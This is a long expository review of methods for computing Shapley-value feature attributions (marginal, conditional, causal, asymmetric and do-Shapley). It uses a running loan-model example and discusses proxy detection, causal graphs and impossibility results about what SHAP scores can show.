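*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* recommends methods that assume the form of the data's distribution if analysts roughly know it. Otherwise, it recommends generative methods or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, which can fit each regression without further training. On a dataset of shellfish measurements with eight features, the TabPFN method took about 4 minutes on a graphics card and was slightly more accurate than the best earlier method, which took roughly 12 hours on an ordinary processor.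 With 14 features there are 16,384 coalitions (subsets of features), and the most thorough version of the TabPFN method took about three days.

### What the score of 5 means

The loan model needs no estimation. The applicant has an income of 2 and savings of 3, and people with that income have average savings of 1. Knowing the income alone therefore gives v({income}) = 10 × 1 = 10, where marginal SHAP had 0. The other values are the same as before: 0 for knowing nothing, and 30 for knowing the savings or both features. The scores are

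φ(income) = ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (30 − 30) = 5

φ(savings) = ½ × (30 − 0) + ½ × (30 − 10) = 25

The 5 is an average over the two orders in which someone could learn the facts. Someone who learns the income first raises their estimate of the prediction from 0 to 10. Someone who learns the savings first doesn't change their estimate after learning the income, because the savings determine the prediction.

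Income's conditional score is 5 whether income drives savings or savings drive income, because the records are the same in both cases. This score is not the input effect, which is 0 because changing the income entry on the form would not change the output. It is not the upstream effect either, which was a drop of 10 if income drives savings and 0 if savings drive income.

Another applicant has an income of 2 and savings of 0. Their prediction is 0, which is the average, but income still gets a score of 5 and savings get −5, because this person has saved less than we would expect from their income.

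### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on whether the user wants an explanation "true to the model" or "true to the data". Their LendingClub experiment illustrates the first case, and there marginal scores identified the entries that lowered the predicted risk of default fastest. A second experiment illustrates the second case, in which the user might be a biologist who cares about genes and not about a particular regression.

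For this they used activity data for 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 values plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only some genes from a correlated group. They ranked all the genes by the average size of their SHAP scores, once with conditional SHAP and once with marginal SHAP. Down to each position, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 causal genes than the marginal ranking.

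A lasso may drop a causal gene and keep a correlated neighbour. Marginal SHAP then gives the dropped gene no credit, while conditional SHAP gives it a share of the neighbour's. Conditional SHAP also gives credit to genes that have no effect but correlate with a causal one, so a high score is a reason to test a gene, not evidence that it affects the response. The simulation was also an easy case for any method based on association, because only the 40 genes and random noise affected the response. In real patients, an unmeasured factor such as age could affect both a gene's activity and the response to a drug.

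Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Its marginal scores identified the causal genes about as well as the lasso's conditional scores did. Fitting it took seconds, while calculating conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop. Neither approach can reliably rank every pair of features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that conditional SHAP can't do so when two correlated features have equal effects.

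*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* disputes the slogan, arguing that conditional scores are true to the model as well as to the data. These scores explain the model's output, so they also reflect its mistakes. If a network has not learned a relationship in the data, its conditional scores may not show it either.

### Credit for unused features

The main objection to conditional SHAP is that it gives credit to features that the model ignores, as it did with income. For a linear model of two features with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* derives

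φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

where β₁ and β₂ are the coefficients. If the model ignores the first feature, β₁ is 0, but the score is still ½ρβ₂x₁.

Conditional SHAP can even give credit to a feature that is not an input to the model. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the features to be explained. Conditional SHAP gave it a share of the credit and reduced the credit given to the other features.

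Scores therefore depend on which columns an analyst includes. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that if a table encodes the same fact in m features and the classifier uses only one of them, each feature gets 1/m of the credit. If a loan model's only input is savings, and savings gets a score of 30, adding an unused column with the same savings in another currency would cut that score to 15.

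*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) shows how consistently this happens, using Shapley scores for a feature's importance across a whole dataset. In its simulations, one feature had no effect of its own but was correlated with a feature that had one. The conditional method found it significant in all 60 simulated datasets, and the marginal method did so in 5% of them. The methods agreed on features that were irrelevant and uncorrelated.

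### Whether the score can expose a proxy

Supporters reply that this credit can be useful. A bank may remove sex or race from its model and still discriminate through a proxy, a permitted feature that carries much of the same information. Marginal SHAP always gives the removed attribute a score of 0, but Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional SHAP could reveal the hidden dependence.

In a related test, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when they switched the entry for sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. Its marginal score for sex was zero, but its conditional score was similar to the original network's. An auditor would have been wrong to conclude from the zero that the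 predictions no longer differed between men and women.

But the first network responded to the entry for sex, and the second had learned not to. The conditional scores barely reflect this difference, and by Frye and colleagues' own argument they shouldn't, because they depend only on outputs for real combinations of features. The scores can't show whether a network uses sex directly or uses something correlated with it, a distinction that mattered legally in Datta and colleagues' example of a moving company.

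The loan model shows that a single conditional score reveals little about whether a model uses a feature. If savings also predict income, with E[income | savings] = 0.5 × savings, three different models give these scores for the applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 3.

| Model | Prediction | Conditional score of income | Conditional score of savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 × savings | 30 | 5 | 25 |
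| 4 × income | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 × savings − 4 × income | 22 | 0 | 22 |

Income's score is 5 both when the model ignores income and when it uses only income. In the last row, the model subtracts 4 points for every unit of income, but income's association with savings offsets the penalty, so its score is 0. If income were a protected attribute, an auditor who relied on this score would miss direct discrimination.

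So the reply works only in part. A conditional score for an attribute that the model never receives shows that the predictions carry information about it, but not which feature is responsible. Simpler methods can detect the same association. With one other feature in the model, the score of an unused attribute is half the gap between the average prediction for the person's group and the overall average, which an auditor can calculate directly. Chen and colleagues themselves note that correlation analysis can also find proxies.

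### Splitting the score in two

Since each version leaves something out, *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* proposes reporting both kinds of information. It splits a feature's contribution to a coalition into two steps. The first sets the feature to its actual value while the other missing features keep their previous distribution. The second updates that distribution given the new value. Averaging each step over all feature orders gives an interventional part and a dependent part, which add up to the conditional score. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes a similar split into direct and indirect effects, but requires a causal graph.

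| | Marginal score | Conditional score | Interventional part | Dependent part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Savings | 30 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The split resolves the worst ambiguity, because a feature that the model ignores always has an interventional part of 0. But the interventional part for savings is 25, not the marginal score of 30, because in one of the two orders income has already raised the expected savings from 0 to 1. The interventional parts also lack completeness, and calculating them still requires the conditional distribution.

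*RelShap* (2026) takes a middle position and keeps only the dependencies that the analyst knows. If a form contains a person's age and an age band derived from it, the age determines the band, but when only the band is known, the method still draws age from its overall distribution. In a linear model, this moves half of the band's marginal score to age.

More detail may not help every reader. The paper on decomposition concedes that its distinction may mean little to people outside machine learning. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws every missing feature independently, ignoring all correlations.

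The dependent part also suggests a causal reading that it can't support. The decomposition paper describes the same formula in two settings. In court, a model predicts reoffending from a person's record, which is correlated with race. In a hospital, a model predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate, which is correlated with obesity. In both settings, each feature is present in half of the cases, and the two features agree 70% of the time. For someone with both features, the one that the model uses has an interventional part of 0.4, and the unused one has a dependent part of 0.1.

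The paper argues that obesity deserves its credit because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate, and with it the predicted risk. This claim about the effect of weight on heart rate comes from medical knowledge. If a third factor caused both obesity and a high heart rate, and weight had no effect on heart rate, the dependent part would still be 0.1, but losing weight would not change the prediction.

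## The view that causal attributions need a causal graph of the world

A loan applicant can't learn from either marginal or conditional SHAP what losing an income would do. Income's marginal score is 0 and its conditional score is 5, whether income drives savings or savings drive income. A third group of researchers thinks the scores should depend on which of these is true, so they add a causal graph of the features to the calculation.

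### Intervening on the real features

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes and colleagues define the value function as

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues start from the same formula. They apply the do-operator to the numbers entered into the model, which don't influence one another, so the formula reduces to marginal SHAP. Heskes and colleagues apply the operator to the features themselves. Setting income to 2 then means giving people that income, which may change their savings.

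To calculate v(S), the method works through the graph from causes to effects. It sets the features in S to their values, draws each missing feature from its distribution given its direct causes, and runs the model on the result. A change in one feature can therefore alter its effects but never its causes. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Conditional SHAP draws age from a different distribution when someone has a degree, although granting a degree can't change anyone's age. Marginal SHAP leaves the distribution of seniority unchanged, although education affects seniority.

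For the loan model, suppose that income affects savings. Giving people an income of 2 then raises their average savings to 1, so v({income}) is 10. All the values are the same as in conditional SHAP, so income again gets 5 and savings 25. But if savings affect income instead, or having wealthy parents affects both, giving people an income of 2 leaves their average savings at 0. Then v({income}) is 0, so income gets 0 and savings 30, as in marginal SHAP.

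### Direct and indirect parts

Heskes and colleagues split each feature's contribution to a coalition into two steps. The first puts the feature's value into the model while the missing features keep their previous distribution, and the resulting change in the output is the direct effect. The second updates that distribution to reflect the intervention on the feature, and the further change is the indirect effect. Averaging each effect over all feature orders gives the direct and indirect parts of the feature's score.

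If income drives savings, income's score of 5 is entirely indirect, and savings' score of 25 is entirely direct. If the model also added 4 points for every unit of income, income's score would have a direct part of 8 and an indirect part of 5.

Splitting conditional SHAP into interventional and dependent parts uses the same two steps, but the second step uses observed correlations between features. With the do-operator, the indirect part is 0 if the correlation comes only from a hidden common cause.

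Marginal SHAP includes no indirect effects, because the values of the missing features don't depend on those of the known features. Heskes and colleagues object that it ignores root causes, such as genetic markers, whose influence on a prediction passes through other features. Janzing and colleagues could reply that they set out to measure only input effects, which these causes don't have.

### Changing the order instead

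Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had already proposed another way to use causal knowledge. They keep the conditional value function but average only over feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. This drops the symmetry axiom and keeps the other three. They argue that symmetry is too strict when two features carry the same information. For example, someone's date of birth and age predict a model's output equally well, so symmetry requires giving them equal credit. An analyst may instead want to credit the date of birth because it determines the age.

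In the loan model, if income drives savings, the only permitted order is income first. Income then gets 10 and savings get 20.

The method can use partial causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They assumed only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small conditional score but the largest asymmetric score, about 3% of the network's accuracy. Its asymmetric score was larger because sex helps predict several of the later features, including marital status, occupation and working hours.

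These scores still come from observed differences between groups. To read them causally, we have to assume that nothing outside the data influences both the early features and the later ones. This assumption is plausible for sex but less so for native country.

### One dataset, four explanations

Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on four causal graphs that produce the same data. In the first, a chain, the feature that the model ignores causes the one that it uses, as the season causes the temperature in a model of bike rentals. In the second, a fork, the feature that the model uses causes the one that it ignores. In the third, a hidden factor causes both features, as a genetic predisposition might cause both obesity and sleep apnoea. In the fourth, the two features cause each other, as obesity and sleep apnoea may each make the other worse.

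Their formulas give these scores for the loan applicant, with income first and savings second.

| Causal graph | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income drives savings | 0, 30 | 5, 25 | 10, 20 | 5, 25 | 10, 20 |
| Savings drive income | 0, 30 | 5, 25 | 0, 30 | 0, 30 | 0, 30 |
| A third factor drives both | 0, 30 | 5, 25 | 5, 25 | 0, 30 | 0, 30 |
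| Each drives the other | 0, 30 | 5, 25 | 5, 25 | 5, 25 | 5, 25 |

The marginal and conditional scores are the same in every row. The asymmetric conditional scores change with the direction of the arrow, but they are the same for a hidden common cause as for mutual influence, because neither case puts the features in a causal order. Only the two causal methods give income a score of 0 in exactly the cases where changing income would not change savings. The scores in the last row also depend on the assumption that, when there is feedback between the features, fixing one shifts the other as much as observing it would.

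Another weakness of asymmetric scores is that they can change when an analyst adds an arrow of zero strength to the causal graph. For example, the XOR function outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent and equally often 0 and 1, the average output is 1/2, and each input gets a score of 1/4 when the output is 1. Adding a zero-strength arrow from the first input to the second changes neither the data nor the model, but the first input must now come before the second in the ordering used to compute the scores. Knowing the first input alone leaves the average at 1/2, so its asymmetric score falls to 0 and the second input's score rises to 1/2. Reversing the arrow would swap the two scores. Symmetric causal scores stay at 1/4 each in both cases.

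Heskes and colleagues prefer asymmetric scores only where causes follow a clear order in time. They draw on psychology to argue that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal, and tend to blame the first cause in a chain of events. They illustrate the choice with a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., built from decision trees. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, which is cool for October and warm for December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the first day and 6,241 for the second. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, asymmetric scores attributed them mostly to the season, and symmetric causal scores attributed them to both temperature and season. The example shows how the methods differ but not which is right, and the researchers say that user studies are still needed.

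### Half of the upstream effect

Even with the right graph, a causal Shapley value is not the effect of changing the feature. If income drives savings, losing the income lowers the applicant's prediction by 10, but income's causal Shapley value is 5 because it averages over two orders of setting the features. When income is set first, savings respond to it and the average prediction rises by 10. Only this order is relevant to the applicant's question. When savings are set first, the intervention holds them at 3, so setting income afterwards has no effect.

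The asymmetric score for income is 10, which matches the upstream effect. But the asymmetric score for savings is 20, although lowering the applicant's savings to the average would reduce the prediction by 30. No method with completeness could report both effects, because they add up to 40 and the prediction is only 30 above the average. Both effects include the 10 points that pass from income through savings, but scores that must add up to 30 can include those points only once.

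The match for income also depends on the model being linear. Suppose the bank's model instead gave a 1 to anyone with savings of at least 2.5 and a 0 to everyone else. Losing the income would lower this applicant's savings from 3 to 2, and so lower the output from 1 to 0. The asymmetric score would be the amount by which an income of 2 raises the share of people who get a 1, which is less than 1. The value function describes the effect of an intervention on a population and does not account for the extra savings that we know this applicant has. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. They write that explaining a particular outcome would require a counterfactual value function, which they leave to future work.

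### From predictions to outcomes

A debt counsellor cares about whether the customer repays the loan, not about the bank's prediction. In *do-Shapley values*, the real outcome Y takes the place of the model's output:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, give the example of a video streaming company that wants to know how sales calls, discounts and reported bugs affect whether customers stay. If the outcome Y is the output of a model, the paper's formula for causal contributions reduces to causal Shapley values.

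They also prove that do-Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms, which, unlike Shapley's, involve causes. One axiom gives a score of 0 to any variable if intervening on it never changes the distribution of Y. Another requires the scores of each group of variables to add up, as nearly as possible, to the effect of intervening on the whole group. The result singles out a value function only because the axioms already require the scores to approximate the effects of interventions.

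A bank can rerun its model with different inputs, but it has to infer v(S) from records because it can't change its customers' circumstances to see what happens. This is possible only if v(S) is *identifiable*, meaning that the causal graph and the distribution of the recorded data together determine it. Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are identifiable if no variable is linked to one of its own direct effects through unrecorded common causes. This condition fails if income affects savings and unrecorded parental wealth increases both. The records then show how savings vary with income, but not how much of that variation income causes.

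Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that the effect of intervening on every coalition of features is identifiable if and only if the effect of intervening on each single feature is. With 20 features, an analyst needs to check 20 effects instead of about a million.

Jung and colleagues offer three estimators. In the drug example, inverse probability weighting weights each patient who took the drug by 1 divided by the probability that someone of their gender would take it. Each treated man then counts 4.1 times and each treated woman 1.3 times, which restores the gender mix of the whole population and gives the correct recovery rate of 83%. Outcome regression predicts recovery from gender and treatment, then averages the predictions over the whole population, much as the adjustment formula does. Double machine learning combines these two methods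 and converges on the right answer if either component is accurate.

In simulations with three different graphs and up to 1,000 samples, the third estimator still converged when the researchers deliberately misspecified one of its components. Its ranking of the features correlated with the true do-Shapley ranking at between 0.8 and 1. For conditional SHAP, the correlation ranged from −0.74 to 0.52. But the estimators received the true graph in every test, so the simulations don't show how well they work when the graph is wrong.

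### Computing the scores

The main practical obstacle is the number of coalitions. Jung and colleagues' approach needs a formula for each one and fitted models for its terms. Parafita and colleagues avoid this by training a single structural causal model. The analyst supplies the graph, and neural networks learn equations that reproduce the recorded data. To find v(S), the program replaces the equations for the features in S with constants and draws samples from the altered model. The learned equations may differ from the real ones, but if v(S) is identifiable, every model with the right graph and data distribution gives the same value.

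In a test on data from a known causal model, repeated 30 times, trained models gave more accurate scores the closer they came to the data's distribution. Linear equations did badly because they could not fit the data, while the more flexible networks came close to the true values. In a separate test with 100 features, training took 16 seconds and explaining one case took about 21 minutes.

Part of that speed comes from noticing that many coalitions have the same value. In the loan model, once savings are fixed, fixing income too makes no difference, so v({income, savings}) equals v({savings}). Witter and colleagues group these coalitions and run the model once per group, which gives exact scores. The number of groups can range from the number of features to the number of coalitions. Across 156 real datasets, it was often well below the maximum. With one model run per group, the error fell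 to the limit of the computer's precision, while standard sampling methods were still inexact after twice as many runs.

The true graphs of these datasets are unknown, so Witter and colleagues learned graphs from the data with an algorithm and treated them as correct. Their experiment therefore tests the arithmetic, not the causal claims. They suggest studying the effect of a wrong graph in future work.

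### Finding the graph in the data

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to do without an expert's graph. It uses the PC algorithm, which starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes the line if the two are independent once we know some of the others. The algorithm then works out the direction of some of the remaining lines. For example, if two unconnected variables share a neighbour, the pattern of independence can show that both arrows point to the neighbour. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow.

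Causal SHAP calculates each feature's score with a causal value function, multiplies it by the feature's share of total causal strength, and rescales the results so they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Ng and colleagues report that this lowers the scores of features that are merely correlated with the target.

In the loan model, the extra weighting seems to create a problem of its own. Suppose the algorithms correctly find that income drives savings and estimate the strengths without error. The total effect on the output is 5 per unit of income and 10 per unit of savings, so the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. Weighting changes the causal scores from 5 and 25 to about 1.7 and 16.7. These no longer add up to the correct total, so the last step rescales them to 2.7 and 27.3. Income's score was already half of the upstream effect before the weighting, and is now about a quarter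 of it.

The PC algorithm also could not determine the direction of the arrow from these two features alone. Income and savings are correlated whichever one causes the other, so the data have no pattern of independence that would reveal the direction.

### Giving credit to arrows

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, argue that the problem with causal Shapley values comes from intervening on whole features. When savings come first in the loan example, they get credit for all 30 points, including the 10 due to income.

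DAG-SHAP treats the arrows of the graph as the players. Intervening on an arrow fixes the value that one feature passes to one of its effects and leaves the feature's other arrows unchanged. An arrow into a feature must come before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows. In the loan model, the arrow from income to savings gets 10 and the arrow from savings to the output gets 20, the same as the asymmetric scores.

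The two methods differ when features interact. If the model multiplied income by savings, asymmetric scores would always introduce income before savings, so they could never credit income with what it adds once savings are known. DAG-SHAP can introduce the direct arrow from income to the output last, after savings have had their effect.

Sun and colleagues tested DAG-SHAP on a neural network trained on synthetic data with four features, two of which influence the other two. DAG-SHAP's average error was 6.8, compared with 19.8 for marginal SHAP, 58.8 for symmetric causal scores and 78.9 for asymmetric ones. It also had the smallest error on two real income datasets.

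But the researchers built the correct answers by splitting each feature into copies, one for each outgoing arrow, and adding up the copies' asymmetric causal scores. Each copy has only one outgoing arrow, so scoring the copies amounts to scoring the arrows. As in Janzing and colleagues' experiments, the benchmark and the winning method calculate the same quantity. The other methods' large errors confirm that they measure a different quantity, which doesn't make them wrong.

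### When the graph is uncertain

The main objection to this approach is that analysts seldom know the graph. Frye and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning datasets often have hundreds or thousands of features, that a full causal model of them is exceedingly rare, and that algorithms that search for one vary greatly in quality. Parafita and colleagues concede that their scores are sensitive to a wrong graph and that their method, unlike Jung and colleagues' third estimator, has no built-in protection against errors in its components. That protection covers errors in the fitted models, but no estimator can correct a graph with an arrow in the wrong direction.

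Heskes and colleagues require only a partial causal order of the features, which is easier to supply than a full graph. The user sorts the features into ordered groups, such as season before weather, and states for each group whether its members are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. The *shapr* software (2025) works this way. In a 2025 talk, Bucur, one of Heskes's co-authors, recommended using causal information whenever it is available, even if the graph is partial.

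A partial order is easier to supply than a full graph, but the remaining choices still affect the scores. Suppose the bank's analyst puts income and savings in one group. Income gets a score of 0 if the analyst attributes their correlation to a hidden common cause, and 5 if the analyst assumes that they influence each other. When all features are in a single group, assuming a common cause always produces marginal SHAP, and assuming mutual influence always produces conditional SHAP.

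Supporters of causal scores can use this result to argue that an analyst who predicts the results of real changes from marginal SHAP, without drawing a graph, has in effect assumed that no feature influences another. The argument is sound for upstream effects, where leaving out the graph hides the assumption but does not remove it. It does not apply to someone who wants the input effect, because the bank can measure that by changing the form, whatever the graph of the world looks like.

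It is more honest to calculate an upstream effect under each plausible graph. In the loan model, losing the income lowers the prediction by 10 if income drives savings and by 0 if savings drive income, and other values are possible if a third factor is also involved. More records of the same kind won't narrow this range, but evidence from an intervention could, such as what happened to people's savings after they lost their jobs in a factory closure.

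## The view that SHAP scores cannot say what a change would do

The views described so far differ on how to treat correlated features. A model with a single input has no correlated features, but its SHAP score can still mislead someone who wants to know what changing that input would do.

Suppose a model computes f(x) = x², and x is normally distributed in the data with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average output is 1. The only coalitions are the empty one and the one that contains x, so marginal, conditional and causal SHAP all give the same score, x² − 1.

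At x = −2 the score is +3, but raising x to −1 cuts the output from 4 to 1. At x = 1 the score is 0, but raising x to 2 lifts the output from 1 to 4. An analyst who uses the score's sign to predict whether a slightly higher x would raise the output will be wrong in half of all cases. This is because the score is positive when x is more than 1 away from 0, while the output rises with x only when x is positive. When x is normally distributed around 0, its distance from 0 doesn't help predict its sign.

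The score of +3 is still a causal effect in Janzing and colleagues' sense, because overwriting every x in the data with −2 raises the average output from 1 to 4. This is the effect of moving from typical values to −2, but a what-if question is usually about moving from −2 to some other value.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that also checking whether x is above or below its average isn't enough. Its example model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with the same distribution of x, so the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a score of +2. This is the model's highest output, so any change in x will lower the output. Yet because their x is above average and its score is positive, they might raise x further in the hope of a better result.

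*Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026), which describes a system for flagging job advertisements that may lead to labour exploitation, still treats the sign of a SHAP value as showing whether a feature's presence raises or lowers the predicted risk. For logistic regression, one of the paper's three types of model, this is correct on the log-odds scale, because the score of a feature that is present has the same sign as its coefficient. The other two types combine many decision trees, and their SHAP signs are not guaranteed to show the direction of a feature's effect.

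### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem extends far beyond curves like x². Its theorem applies to any attribution method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f(x) = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ), then each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

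The theorem concerns what happens to the output when one feature changes by at most δ and the others stay the same. Bilodeau and colleagues consider two tasks. In the recourse task, the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. In the spurious-feature task, the user wants to know whether the output responds to the feature at all, for example whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

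They treat the user as someone carrying out a statistical test. The user looks at the scores and decides whether to reject a null hypothesis, such as "the model is constant in this feature near this input". Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is false, and specificity is the probability of keeping it when it is true. A perfect test has a value of 1 for both. A user who ignores the scores and rejects the hypothesis whenever a biased coin lands heads, which it does 70% of the time, has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. For a coin, the two always add up to 1. According to the theorem, no test that uses only the scores can guarantee anything better:

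specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Both figures are worst cases over all the models the user can't rule out. The proof assumes that the possible models include piecewise linear functions, which many ordinary neural networks can represent. It also assumes that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood the user is asking about, so that the model's behaviour further away can affect the average output.

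The loan model illustrates the proof. Suppose that half of the bank's customers have savings between 2 and 4, with an average of 3, and the other half have savings of −3, so the overall average is still 0. We can then build three models that depend only on savings and consist of straight lines.

| Model | Output at −3 | Output at 3 | Average output | Score of savings | Output at 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
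| 10 × savings | −30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| 60 − 10 × savings between 2 and 4, rising below 2 | −30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 10 × savings between 2 and 4, steeper below 2 | −90 | 30 | −30 | 60 | 40 |

For an applicant with savings of 3, the first two models give the same prediction and the same score, but one more unit of savings raises the first model's output by 10 and lowers the second's by 10. The third model's output changes with this applicant's savings exactly as the first's does, but its score is twice as large because its outputs for other customers are different.

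A test based on the scores can't tell the first two models apart. If it rejects the hypothesis with probability r for one of them, it must reject it with the same probability for the other. Its sensitivity is therefore at most r and its specificity at most 1 − r, which gives the inequality.

In an appendix, Bilodeau and colleagues limit the result to marginal SHAP. Conditional SHAP doesn't have the linearity property. For example, income got a conditional score of 5 even though it contributes nothing to the original loan model. But conditional scores are no safer as a guide to what a change would do. The marginal, conditional and causal scores are equal when the features are independent, so all of these methods fail on the three models above.

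The errors also occur in simpler models than those in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues find that, for a simple class of polynomials, the sign of the score misleads the user in 25% to 50% of cases.

### Tests on trained networks

A theorem about worst cases does not show how SHAP performs on ordinary networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also reports experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on wine quality, and three image datasets, including the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset and computed attribution scores for their outputs on 20 test examples. They then compared the scores with how each network's output changed when they altered a feature.

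In almost all of these tests, SHAP did about as well as random guessing on both the recourse task and the spurious-feature task. Bilodeau and colleagues judged the methods by sensitivity and specificity because accuracy alone can be misleading. If a network ignores 90% of the features, a user who calls every feature irrelevant will be right 90% of the time without looking at any scores.

Two simpler methods, the gradient and LIME, did better than SHAP on some of the tabular tasks. The gradient is the slope of the output at the input. For x² at x = −2 it is −4, which correctly shows that a small increase in x lowers the output. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, usually giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Neither method has to satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. On the image tasks, however, they did no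 better than SHAP.

### Recourse for similar people

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some continuous models, no method that gives each feature a single score can both provide recourse and be robust. This holds whether or not the scores add up to a particular total. Providing recourse means that if a person can get a good enough result with a change that is within reach, the scores point towards such a change, with a positive score for a feature to increase and a negative one for a feature to reduce. Robustness means that a tiny difference between two people never makes their scores jump.

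The paper illustrates the idea of the proof with the function x². Suppose people want to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by up to 2. Anyone with x below −0.75 must move left, anyone with x above 0.75 must move right, and anyone in between can move either way. A score whose sign shows which way to move must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If the score is continuous, it must equal 0 somewhere in between. A person at that point gets no direction from the score, although moving either way would succeed.

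The SHAP score for x² is continuous, so it must sometimes fail to provide recourse. It fails at x = −2, for example, where the score of +3 indicates that x should increase to raise the output. Increasing x by up to 2 actually lowers the output, while decreasing x raises it.

Counterfactual explanations have the opposite weakness. They search for the nearest input that would get the desired result, so they provide recourse whenever it is achievable, but they can give very different advice to similar people. Suppose a model with two features rejects everyone inside a circle. Every point on the circle is equally near to a person at the centre, so two almost identical people on either side of the centre will get opposite advice.

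Fokkema and colleagues also tried existing attribution methods on an automated check of profile pictures. The check accepts a picture if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background is large enough. One rejected picture would have passed with a darker background. Integrated gradients gave every pixel a score of 0, and SHAP gave them all the same tiny negative value. Someone who followed the SHAP scores would have darkened the whole picture slightly and left the contrast unchanged.

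Fokkema and colleagues think recourse matters more than robustness if users have to choose between them. They also suggest reporting several directions instead of one, which would avoid the forced 0 in the middle of the x² curve. Some models allow both properties. If the acceptable inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it, every rejected person has a single nearest acceptable input, which moves smoothly as the person's features change. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but there is no reason to expect most networks to.

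### Features that can't change the prediction

Another group of critics compares SHAP scores with what they can prove logically about a model. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. Changing only an irrelevant feature never changes the prediction.

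Their example is a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. For an input of four zeros, the output is 0. Switching any one of the last three features changes the output to 1, but switching the first has no effect, so the first feature is irrelevant. Yet with all 16 inputs equally likely, SHAP gives the first feature the largest score in absolute terms, 0.17, and each of the others −0.12.

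The calculation behind the 0.17 is correct. The output is 1 for three of the 16 inputs. Setting the first feature to 0 doubles this share from 3/16 to 6/16, so a 0 there makes an output of 1 more likely on average. But it makes no difference when the other three features are all 0.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features to see how common such cases are. In 62% of these functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. This happened for 10% of all combinations of function and input, so the 62% figure overstates the risk for a typical prediction. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in only 0.2% of combinations. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of binary features.

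The opposite error also occurs. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can get a score of 0. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example with two features. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first feature is 0, the output is 2 when the second feature is 1 and −2 when it is 0. For the input (1, 1), SHAP gives the first feature a score of 0 and the second 0.5. Yet switching the first feature would change the output from 1 to 2, while switching the second would leave it at 1. The first feature scores 0 because SHAP averages its contribution over both orders of adding the features, and that contribution is 0.5 when it is added first and −0.5 when it is added second.

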